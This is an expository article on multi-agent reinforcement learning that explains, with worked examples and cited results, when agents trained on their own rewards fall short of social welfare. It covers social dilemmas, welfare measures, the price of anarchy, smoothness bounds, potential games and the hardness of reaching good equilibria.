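# Individual rewards and social welfare in multi-agent reinforcement learning

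## What does each learner maximise, and what is social welfare?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. They may, for example, steer robots through a warehouse or trade in an electronic market. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. These rewards often measure only the agent's own success, such as the parcels it delivered or the profit it made. Agents that each learn to do well by such a measure can still reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. To see when this happens, we need to define exactly what each agent maximises and what it means for the group to do well.

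### Learning from reward

Take a single agent first. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is one number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: for every state, a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, and the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return. In a task that never ends this sum could grow without limit, so most work shrinks a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by a factor $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

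$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent readings of $\gamma$. It can set how much weight later rewards carry, or $1-\gamma$ can be the chance that the task ends after each step. In both readings, $\gamma$ is part of the goal rather than a technical setting. The textbook's example is a Mars rover returning to base. A steep slope leads straight there, with equal chances of arriving (+10) and a fatal fall (−10), so its expected reward is 0. A longer route past two sites is slower but less likely to end in disaster. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the long route is worth 4.1 and the best policy takes it. With the same rover and terrain but $\gamma = 0.5$, the distant reward is discounted so heavily that the slope is the better choice.

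Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, works by estimating values. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step the algorithm moves this estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, namely the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

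$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

If the current estimate is 2, the target is 4 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep learning about the alternatives. For one agent in a small environment with fixed rules, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate.

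Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains a basic method, REINFORCE, step by step. The agent acts for an episode, and the algorithm then makes each action more likely by an amount that grows with the return that followed it, or less likely if that return was negative.

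Neither method has a place for anybody else's reward, unless someone writes it into $r$.

### Several agents, several rewards

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each step all $n$ agents choose their actions at once, and these actions together with the current state fix the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ has a reward function $r_i$ of its own, which may depend on what everybody did. In the model that Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) use in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, agent $i$ learns a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises its own expected return:

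$$R_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, given the state and all agents' actions at that step. Agent $i$ controls only one of the policies on the left, but its return depends on all of them. In general, the best policy for agent $i$ is therefore undefined until we specify what the other agents do.

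In a small grid world that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, agents with different skill levels move around and collect items. They can collect an item only if the agents next to it try at the same time and have enough combined skill. The designer can give every agent +1 whenever anyone collects an item, or give +1 only to the agents who took part. These rewards create two different games on the same grid with the same moves. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues observe in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends directly on how the designer defines the reward functions.

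If all agents always receive the same reward, the game is a common-payoff game. Interests coincide, everyone agrees on which outcome is best, and what remains is the difficulty of getting there together. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Most situations outside the laboratory are neither. In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, places every market and every system whose agents have separate owners outside the two pure cases. (Textbooks speak of general-sum games, a wider term that puts no restriction on the rewards at all.)

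### Task reward and training reward

So far, "reward" has meant the task reward, the number the environment gives an agent for its own performance. The learning algorithm need not maximise this number, because designers can add terms to it before it reaches the algorithm. The result is the training reward. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) is a clear early example. It trains the policy on the sum of the environment's reward and an "intrinsic" reward, which a small network computes from the players' recent or expected rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) describes two simpler additions, a bonus proportional to the group's average reward and a penalty for any agent that earns less than the average.

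Individual rewards and social welfare measures both reflect someone's purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separately considers the case where a designer has a goal and sends an agent a learning signal meant to reflect it. The designer may observe things that the agent does not. The designer's goal, the environment's reward and the algorithm's objective can therefore be three different quantities. An agent whose training reward includes other agents' success is no longer selfish in the sense of maximising its own task reward, even if its algorithm is unchanged.

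### A gift worth more than it costs

The following game has one state and one step, which makes it about the smallest Markov game there is. Each of two players starts with 1 unit. Each may pay 1 to give the other player 3. Paying counts as cooperating and keeping the unit as defecting. Player 1's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
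| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, player 1 gets 1 more by defecting, which is the amount a player gives up to make the gift. A strategy is dominant if it does better than the alternatives whatever the other players do, and here defecting is dominant for both players.

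A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Garrido-Merchán describes it in terms of learning, as a point where another improvement step by any single agent changes nothing. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting while the other cooperates. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

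Yet both players would be better off with 3 each from mutual cooperation than with 1 each from mutual defection. A change like this, which makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off, is a Pareto improvement. An outcome that admits no Pareto improvement is Pareto-optimal. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, and so are the two lopsided outcomes, because any change from them would leave the player with 4 worse off. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak recommendation, since it applies here even when one player pays for everything and ends with nothing.

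A little algebra brings out why a learning algorithm goes wrong here. Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 cooperates and $q$ the probability that player 2 does. Then

$$R_1 = 1 - p + 3q, \qquad R_2 = 1 - q + 3p$$

Raising $p$ lowers $R_1$ at a rate of 1 for every value of $q$. It also raises $R_2$ at a rate of 3, but player 1's update does not include this effect. A policy-gradient learner that trains on $R_1$ alone will push $p$ towards 0, which is correct for maximising $R_1$.

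Social dilemmas are games like this one, in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. In other games, the good outcome is an equilibrium, but the players may still fail to reach it. In a stag hunt, two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

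| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy. Each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the hunters randomise and each gets 3 on average. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag is worth $4q$ on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the better choice only if the hunter believes $q$ exceeds three quarters.

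The choice of a single weight in the reward function can determine which of the two kinds of game the learners play. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two commuters who can each take a taxi or a train. A taxi costs 20, or 10 each if they share it, and takes 10 units of time. The train costs 5 and takes 30. If both commuters weigh money and time equally, a taxi alone gives a reward of −30 and the train −35, so each does better by taxi whatever the other does. If money counts three times as much, a shared taxi gives −40, the train −45 and a taxi alone −70, so the choice becomes a stag hunt with the taxi as the stag.

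### Adding up the group

Social welfare measures how well all affected parties do together. The most common measure is the sum of returns, $\sum_i R_i$, which economists call utilitarian welfare. Two alternatives are the return of the worst-off agent, $\min_i R_i$, and the product of returns, $\prod_i R_i$, which is higher when the total is larger or the split is more even. Albrecht and colleagues use the product to measure fairness. For example, the pairs (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all add up to 6, but their products are 5, 8 and 9.

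All of these should be calculated from task rewards. If a designer trains both players of the gift game on the sum of their two task rewards, mutual cooperation gives each player a training reward of 6. Adding the two training rewards gives 12, which counts every unit of task reward twice.

The table below shows the measures for the gift game. Its last column is for a variant in which all of player 2's rewards are multiplied by 10.

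| Outcome | Rewards | Sum | Worst-off | Product | Sum, player 2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Before the rescaling, every measure ranks mutual cooperation highest. The best sum is three times the sum at the equilibrium, a ratio that game theorists call the price of anarchy. The measures disagree about the other outcomes. A one-sided gift ranks above mutual defection by the sum, because each gift adds 2 units to the total, but it ranks last by the worst-off player's payoff or by the product of the payoffs.

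The rescaling doesn't change either player's incentives. Player 2 now compares 40 with 30 instead of 4 with 3 when player 1 cooperates, and 10 with 0 instead of 1 with 0 when player 1 defects, and so still defects. But mutual cooperation, with a sum of 33, no longer has the highest total. The sum is now 40 when player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. A designer who maximises the sum would therefore aim for an outcome in which player 2 exploits player 1, even though only the units have changed.

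Game theorists have long known that multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do, does not change best responses or Nash equilibria. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that among transformations that work on each player's payoff outcome by outcome, no others preserve best responses or Nash equilibria in every game. (Multiplying does change the size of a policy-gradient step, since the return enters it as a factor, but not its direction.) Adding such an amount can reverse the welfare ranking of two outcomes while leaving incentives the same, so one cannot infer welfare from incentives alone. In $R_1 = 1 - p + 3q$, the gift, $3q$, depends only on the other player. If it shrinks to $0.5q$, defection still dominates by the same margin of 1, but mutual cooperation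 now gives each player only 0.5, and mutual defection becomes the best outcome by any of the measures.

A sum of task rewards therefore makes sense only if the units are comparable, and so does the worst-off measure. Between (3, 1) and (2, 2), the second has the higher minimum, but multiplying player 2's rewards by 10 gives (3, 10) and (2, 20), where the first does. Rescaling doesn't change how the product ranks outcomes, because a factor of 10 multiplies every outcome's product alike, but the ranking does depend on where zero is set. If 2 is subtracted from every reward in the gift game, which again changes no incentives, mutual cooperation becomes (1, 1) and mutual defection becomes (−1, −1), so both have a product of 1. Albrecht and colleagues note a related problem: if any agent's return is 0, the product is 0 whatever the others get.

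Units are rarely a problem in benchmark environments, because the designers define every agent's reward in the same unit. Willis and colleagues use the unweighted sum of rewards, as is common in the field, and in their apple-harvesting environments each apple is worth 1 to whichever agent picks it. Comparing rewards is much harder to defend when one firm's agent measures them in euros and another's in minutes. People who agree on the units can still disagree about which measure should count.

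### Three ways to miss the optimum

The welfare optimum is the joint policy with the highest welfare, measured as the sum of the agents' rewards in agreed units. Agents that train on their own rewards can miss it because their incentives are wrong, they reach the wrong equilibrium, or learning fails.

The gift game is a case of wrong incentives, because its optimum is not an equilibrium. Better algorithms make the outcome worse, since agents that find their best replies more reliably are more likely to end up with 1 each. If the players meet only once, fixing this requires changing either the game or what the agents maximise.

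In the stag hunt, the optimum is an equilibrium, since neither hunter would leave the stag while the other stays. Two hare hunters are in a worse equilibrium, earning 6 in total instead of 8, and neither can do better by switching alone. Albrecht and colleagues explain how independent learners end up there. Early in training, the agents act more or less at random. Against a partner who picks each animal half the time, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so both agents shift towards hare, which lowers the average reward for stag further.

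Learning can also fail when there is no conflict and no rival equilibrium. In the grid world with a shared reward, an agent that tugs at an item beyond its strength receives +1 whenever two others succeed elsewhere, so its algorithm reinforces the useless tugging. Sometimes the agents never discover the good behaviour. Willis and colleagues had this problem in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. If the river starts out badly polluted, an agent has to clean for many steps in a row before any apples appear, and random exploration seldom does that. For the single-agent runs in which they tuned their algorithm, they capped the pollution so that any cleaning would bring some apples.

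When agents settle below the optimum, the designer can look for the cause by testing for equilibrium one player at a time. The designer freezes all agents but one, trains that one further, and repeats this for each agent. If any agent finds a better reply, the learning had not finished. If none does, the group is probably at an equilibrium, and the designer can repeat the test at the optimum, if it is known. If an agent gains by leaving the optimum, that suggests a problem with the incentives. If none does, the group has settled on the wrong equilibrium. The test can miss a better reply if the agent searches badly.

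## When does maximising your own reward harm the group?

In the gift game, where the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, adding their expected rewards $R_1 = 1 - p + 3q$ and $R_2 = 1 - q + 3p$ gives the social welfare:

$$W = R_1 + R_2 = 2 + 2p + 2q$$

The slope of $W$ in $p$ is +2, but the slope of $R_1$, which a selfish player 1 follows, is −1. Neither slope depends on $p$ or $q$, so selfish learning moves away from the welfare optimum from every starting point. Two players who start at $p = q = 1/2$ have a joint reward of 4, and every update moves it closer to 2, the lowest possible.

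The two slopes differ by 3, which is what the gift is worth to player 2. Economists call this an externality: an effect on others that the person who causes it neither pays for nor gets paid for. In general, if $\theta_i$ is a parameter of agent $i$'s policy, then

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial R_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

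An agent that trains on its own reward follows the first term and ignores the sum, which is the externality. This lowers the group's total reward only if the externality has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude. If a gift is worth only 0.5, for example, the slopes of the agent's own reward and the group's total reward are both negative.

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) studied InvestESG, a simulated economy in which companies decide how much capital to spend on climate mitigation and investors decide which companies to fund. For a simplified version, they derived how one company's spending changes its own expected capital and how it changes the capital of all companies together. The cost is the same in both formulas. The benefit, a lower risk of damaging climate events, counts once in the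 first formula and once per company in the second. With the default settings, they found hardly any conflict between individual and group interests, although InvestESG's designers had presented it as a social dilemma. Investors with an environmental incentive so strong that they practically ignored profit ended up with much the same outcome as selfish ones. A clear dilemma appeared when the researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective.

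### Fear and greed

In the gift game, defecting earns a player more reward whatever the other player does. Other social dilemmas are less severe. Game theorists describe a symmetric two-player dilemma by four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. In a social dilemma, $R$ is greater than both $P$ and $S$, and $2R$ is greater than $T + S$, so players do better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. There must also be a reason to defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) distinguishes greed ($T > R$), the temptation to exploit a cooperator, from fear ($P > S$), the wish not to be exploited. A game with both is a Prisoner's Dilemma, one with only greed is a Chicken game, and one with only fear is a Stag Hunt.

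The table compares the gift game and the stag hunt with a variant of the gift game in which each player loses 2 units if nobody gives.

| Game | $R$ | $T$ | $P$ | $S$ | Greed | Fear | Slope of own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift game | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | −1 |
| Gift game with penalty | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | yes | no | 1 − 2q |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no | yes | 4q − 3 |

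The last column gives the change in player 1's expected reward as $p$ rises, which is $q(R-T) + (1-q)(S-P)$. Greed makes this slope negative when the partner always cooperates ($q = 1$), and fear makes it negative when the partner never does ($q = 0$). If both are present, the slope is negative for every $q$. With greed alone, a selfish learner cooperates more often as long as its partner cooperates less than half the time. Two such learners tend to end up with one cooperating and the other defecting, for a total reward of 4 instead of 6. With fear alone, selfish learners reach the optimum if both start out cooperative enough.

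Researchers do not all define a social dilemma the same way. Duque and colleagues' first definition requires that each player gain by leaving the cooperative outcome, which excludes the stag hunt. Later in the same paper, they include any Markov game whose worst equilibrium has lower welfare than the best achievable, and the stag hunt meets this definition.

For larger groups, the usual tool is a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. As *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains, it plots two curves against the number of *other* players who cooperate: what a player gets by cooperating and what it gets by defecting. Suppose five players each start with 1 unit, and each may pay it to give the other four 0.75 each, again 3 in total:

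| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Payoff from defecting | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating in every column. This gap is called fear in the leftmost column and greed in the rightmost. Payoffs rise from left to right because each additional cooperator adds 0.75 to everybody else's payoff, which is the externality. The table also shows how many players would have to switch from defecting to cooperating together for them to benefit. Two cooperators get 0.75 each, less than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, but three get 1.5 each. The *Review* calls this minimum number the minimum viable coalition size and notes that dilemmas with a larger one generally take more coordination to resolve.

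In a video-game-like environment with hundreds of steps, no single action amounts to cooperating. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore treats cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies, and drawing a Schelling diagram requires producing policies of each kind and mixing them. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) does this by having a language model, GPT-6-Luna, play each agent as either cooperative or purely self-interested. In OpenHarvest, where agents pick apples, defectors got more reward than cooperators for every number of cooperators, so both fear and greed were present. In OpenCleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans, there was greed, because a defector among four cooperators got more reward than a cooperator did when all five agents cooperated. There was no fear, because a lone cooperator among defectors got more than an agent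 in a group of only defectors.

The OpenCleanup result also shows a weakness of Schelling diagrams, which depend on the policies the researcher chose to represent cooperators and defectors. The self-interested agents were allowed to clean, and an agent would have increased its own reward by cleaning even if no others did. Some of the all-defector group's loss therefore came from agents pursuing their own reward poorly, rather than from the incentives.

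Full cooperation is not always best for the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents share a resource and can tag each other to remove them temporarily from play. The researchers sorted the learned policies into two types, and the collective return was highest when seven agents used policies of one type.

### The price of anarchy

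The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. It is 6/2 = 3 in the gift game and 8/6, or about 1.33, in the stag hunt. If the gift is worth $g$ instead of 3, with $g$ greater than 1, mutual cooperation yields $2g$ and mutual defection still yields 2, so the price of anarchy is $g$. Because $g$ can be as large as we like, no bound on the harm of selfish play can hold for all games.

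If we add 10 to every reward in the gift game, mutual cooperation yields 13 each and mutual defection 11 each, so the price of anarchy falls to 26/22, or about 1.18. But a player still gains exactly 1 by defecting, and the group still loses 4 when both defect. If we instead subtract 1 from every reward, the equilibrium rewards sum to zero and the ratio becomes infinite.

The price of anarchy is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly interests conflict in two games, unless zero is a meaningful reference point in both. Zero is meaningful for travel times or money spent, but often not for the rewards in a reinforcement learning benchmark, where a designer may add a small bonus for every step an agent survives. A more robust method is to place the welfare of the worst equilibrium on a scale from the lowest achievable welfare (0) to the highest (1). The gift game then scores 0 with or without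 the extra 10, and the stag hunt scores 0.6. Rescaling one player's rewards still changes these scores.

Duque and colleagues measured a price of anarchy close to 1 in InvestESG with the default settings. The value could be close to 1 just because the economy produces a lot of wealth whatever the agents do. They also found that a very strong environmental incentive hardly changed the outcome, which is better evidence that the default version contains little conflict between individual reward and group welfare.

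### A guarantee for selfish learners

In some games with more structure, the harm to the group is bounded. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. If each cost is a linear function $ax + b$ of the number of users $x$, with $a$ and $b$ non-negative, the total cost in any equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest achievable total.

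A small example reaches this limit. Three drivers, numbered 0 to 2, have six roads, $A_0, A_1, A_2$ and $B_0, B_1, B_2$. Each road takes as many minutes as it has users. Driver $i$ can take a short route over $A_i$ and $B_i$, or a long one over the other two $A$ roads and $B_{i+1}$ (after 2, the numbering returns to 0). If everyone takes the short route, nobody shares a road and the total is 6 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, each driver has one road alone and shares two with one other driver each, which makes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes per driver and 15 in total. A driver who switches alone to the short route would share one road with two others and the other road with one, and would still need 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. Nobody gains by switching alone, so the long routes are an equilibrium, and their total is 15/6 = 5/2 times that of the short routes. The equilibrium is fragile, because a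 driver who switches anyway loses nothing, and either of the others would then save 2 minutes by switching too.

A bound on equilibria is of limited use if the learners never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that for many games the same bound holds under a much weaker condition, called no regret. A player's regret is how much more reward it would have got over many rounds by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the others. A learner has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

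Simple algorithms can make a player's average regret as small as desired, whatever the other players do. One of them keeps a weight for every action and plays actions in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor, which is larger for actions that would have done better in that round. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures by Roughgarden, explains that with $m$ actions, average regret falls to $\epsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $(\log m)/\epsilon^2$.

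No regret is a standard for one's own success only. In the gift game, a player who cooperates in a tenth of the rounds gets 0.1 less per round than it would by always defecting, so a no-regret learner has to give up cooperating almost entirely. (The comparison holds the partner's moves fixed and so leaves out retaliation, which is why repeated play can turn out differently.)

If all players have vanishing regret, their play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint outcomes from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The lectures give a traffic light as an example of a slightly stricter kind of equilibrium, which also meets this condition. Each of two drivers at a crossing gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −5 if both go. If the light lets one driver go at a time, and each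 goes half the time, each gets 0.5 on average. A driver who always stopped would get 0, and one who always went would get −2. Independent coin flips could not produce this pattern, in which exactly one driver goes every time.

Coarse correlated equilibria include all Nash equilibria and many other distributions, some of them worse. Roughgarden describes four players who each choose one of six resources, where the cost of a resource is its number of users. In a pure Nash equilibrium, where no player randomises, they choose four different resources and each have a cost of 1. But they can also cycle forever through outcomes in which two players always share a resource. Each player then has an average cost of 1.5 and zero regret.

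The bound survives because of how Roughgarden proves it. Let $s$ be the current outcome, $s^*$ the optimal one, $C_i$ the cost to player $i$ and $C$ the total. Suppose each player in turn, while all the others stay where they are, tries its part of the optimal outcome. The game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if the costs the players meet in these separate trials never add up to more than a certain mix of the two totals:

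$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

Here $s_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$, and the inequality has to hold for every pair of outcomes. Small values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ mean that the externality the others can impose on any one player is limited. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. In a Nash equilibrium $s$, no player can lower its cost by switching to $s_i^*$, so the current total $C(s)$ is at most the sum on the left.
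2. By smoothness, $C(s)$ is therefore at most $\lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$.
3. Moving the last term to the other side gives $C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} C(s^*)$, provided that $\mu$ is less than 1.

For linear congestion games, take a road that costs as much as it has users. Suppose that $z$ drivers use it now and $y$ would use it in the optimal outcome. Each of those $y$ drivers, trying the road alone, would find at most $z + 1$ drivers on it including itself, so the road adds at most $y(z+1)$ to the sum. For all whole numbers from 0 upwards,

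$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}\,y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,z^2$$

and $y^2$ and $z^2$ are the road's total costs in the optimal and the current outcome. So $\lambda$ is 5/3, $\mu$ is 1/3, and the bound is 5/3 divided by 2/3, which is 5/2. In the three-driver example, both sides are equal on every road.

The proof uses the equilibrium only in step 1, to compare each player's action with one fixed alternative. For no-regret learners, this comparison holds on average over time, because they do about as well as they would with any fixed action. Their average total cost is therefore at most 2.5 times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks with the number of rounds, even if their behaviour never settles down. If players are imperfect, but each driver's cost is at most about 10% higher than it would be with any other choice, the factor rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

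Similar arguments guarantee at least half the optimal welfare in some games where competing firms choose locations, and in certain auctions. They fail when one player's move can be disastrous given the others' current moves. In games where players build a network and disconnection is infinitely costly, a player who switches alone to its part of the optimal network may disconnect everybody, so no finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy the smoothness condition. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) stresses that a smoothness bound can also be higher than the true price of anarchy. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) extends the method to players who give some weight to others' costs.

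The guarantee does not automatically apply to ordinary independent learners. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the environment's rules are fixed. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is exact only while their policies stay fixed, so it fails when they are learning too.

### Potential games

Congestion games are also potential games, which makes selfish learning well behaved. In a potential game, whenever one player changes its action alone, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint outcome changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. If players improve their payoffs one at a time, every move raises $\Phi$, so they can never return to an earlier outcome. A game with finitely many outcomes must then reach one where no player can improve by changing its action alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

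It is tempting to read $\Phi$ as a measure of what is good for the group, but the gift game has a potential too, $\Phi = -p - q$. It is highest when both defect, where welfare is lowest:

| Outcome | Potential, gift game | Welfare, gift game | Potential, stag hunt | Welfare, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (stag) | −2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| One cooperates | −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Both defect (hare) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

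A potential measures only how players' own moves change their own rewards, so it leaves out externalities. Raising the value of a gift from 3 to 100 would not change it. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and a local peak of the potential $\Phi$, since $\Phi$ falls if either player switches alone. But $\Phi$ is highest when both hunt hare, which is also the safer equilibrium against an unpredictable partner. Garrido-Merchán reports that noisy independent learning, in which agents sometimes act at random, selects the safer equilibrium over the one with higher rewards.

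When the potential is close to welfare, it can limit how far the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum. Players who minimise a quantity such as travel time lower $\Phi$ instead of raising it. On a road that takes as many minutes as it has users, $x$ drivers spend $x^2$ minutes in total, and the road's share of the potential is $1 + 2 + \dots + x$, which is between $x^2/2$ and $x^2$. In a network of such roads, the outcome with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium, and its total travel time is therefore at most twice the minimum. If all players receive the same reward, that reward is a potential, and the outcome that maximises it also maximises welfare. Even then, players who move one at a time can get stuck at an equilibrium with lower welfare.

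### How hard is it to find a good equilibrium?

The 5/2 bound limits how bad the outcome can be, but when a game has several equilibria, the group would like to reach one of the best. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) asked how many rounds no-regret learners need to do so. Their assumptions favour the learners. There are only two players with $n$ actions each, both know the whole payoff table, and they may coordinate their learning as they like. The only restriction is that the players' computing time must be at most polynomial in $n$.

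In each round, the two players randomise independently of each other, so their average play over $T$ rounds is a mixture of $T$ distributions of this kind. The traffic light, for instance, is a mixture of two. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for any constant $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a mixture of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ such distributions that is a coarse correlated equilibrium and has the highest welfare such a mixture can achieve, even when both conditions need to hold only up to errors that shrink like a power of $1/n$. Unless P equals NP, which would make many apparently hard problems easy, no efficient learning rule can reach such an equilibrium in substantially fewer than $n$ rounds in every game.

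The proof turns the problem of finding a large clique in a network into a game. A clique is a set of nodes that all have direct links to one another, and in a network of $n$ nodes, even finding one within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the largest is NP-hard. In the game, each player picks a node, and both earn a reward if their nodes are the same or linked, with a tiny bonus if they are the same. Extra actions let a player win a large amount by correctly guessing the opponent's node, so both have to spread their choices over many nodes. High welfare is then possible only if the nodes they use mostly link to each other. A good equilibrium that mixes $T$ distributions therefore reveals a clique at least $1/(2T)$ times the size of the largest. If $T$ could be much smaller than $n$, finding such an equilibrium would approximate the largest clique to within a factor that is NP-hard to achieve.

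Similar hardness results hold when welfare is measured by the payoff of the worst-off player or of one chosen player, instead of the sum of rewards, for mixtures that weight all rounds equally. For such mixtures, even guaranteeing some fixed fraction of the best welfare is NP-hard. If larger errors are acceptable, the evidence for hardness is weaker and rests on a conjecture about finding cliques hidden in random networks.

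The theorem concerns the hardest games of this kind, and typical ones may be much easier. It also does not rule out central planning. Any distribution over the outcomes of such a game is a mixture of at most $n$ independent ones, and linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. A planner who knows the payoffs could compute this equilibrium and tell the players what to do. This would not help in the gift game, where mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, or in any other game that has no good equilibrium to select.

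The planner's task also becomes harder with many players, because the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. Anagnostides and colleagues note that for games with a more compact description, maximising welfare over these equilibria is typically NP-hard as well. For Markov games, they cite a 2023 result by Foster, Golowich and Kakade that rules out efficient no-regret algorithms if regret is measured against alternatives that may depend on the history of play.

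## What happens when agents are trained on their own rewards?

Theory can bound how badly selfish learners do, but it takes experiments to find out where a particular group of them ends up. Researchers have run such experiments in increasingly realistic settings, from a two-by-two payoff table to negotiations in plain English. They usually choose the rewards so that the setting contains a social dilemma. The results therefore show how learners behave in a dilemma, not how often one arises when several agents have separate goals. (InvestESG, for one, contained hardly any conflict with its default settings.)

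### Q-learners in a repeated game

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play a game like the gift game many times and can react to earlier rounds. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied Q-learning agents in this game. Q-learning suits repeated play against an unknown opponent because it needs no model of the opponent and learns during play. If the state records both players' previous moves, an agent can learn a rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

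A selfish agent has good reason to cooperate with a partner who plays tit-for-tat. In the gift game, always cooperating with such a partner earns 3 in every round, while always defecting earns 4 once and 1 from then on. But when two agents learn from scratch, neither has such a partner. Each trains against an opponent whose policy is also changing, and as long as that opponent acts at random, cooperation brings nothing in return. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), early work showed that small networks tend to end up defecting in every round. But Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners learn to cooperate under broad conditions.

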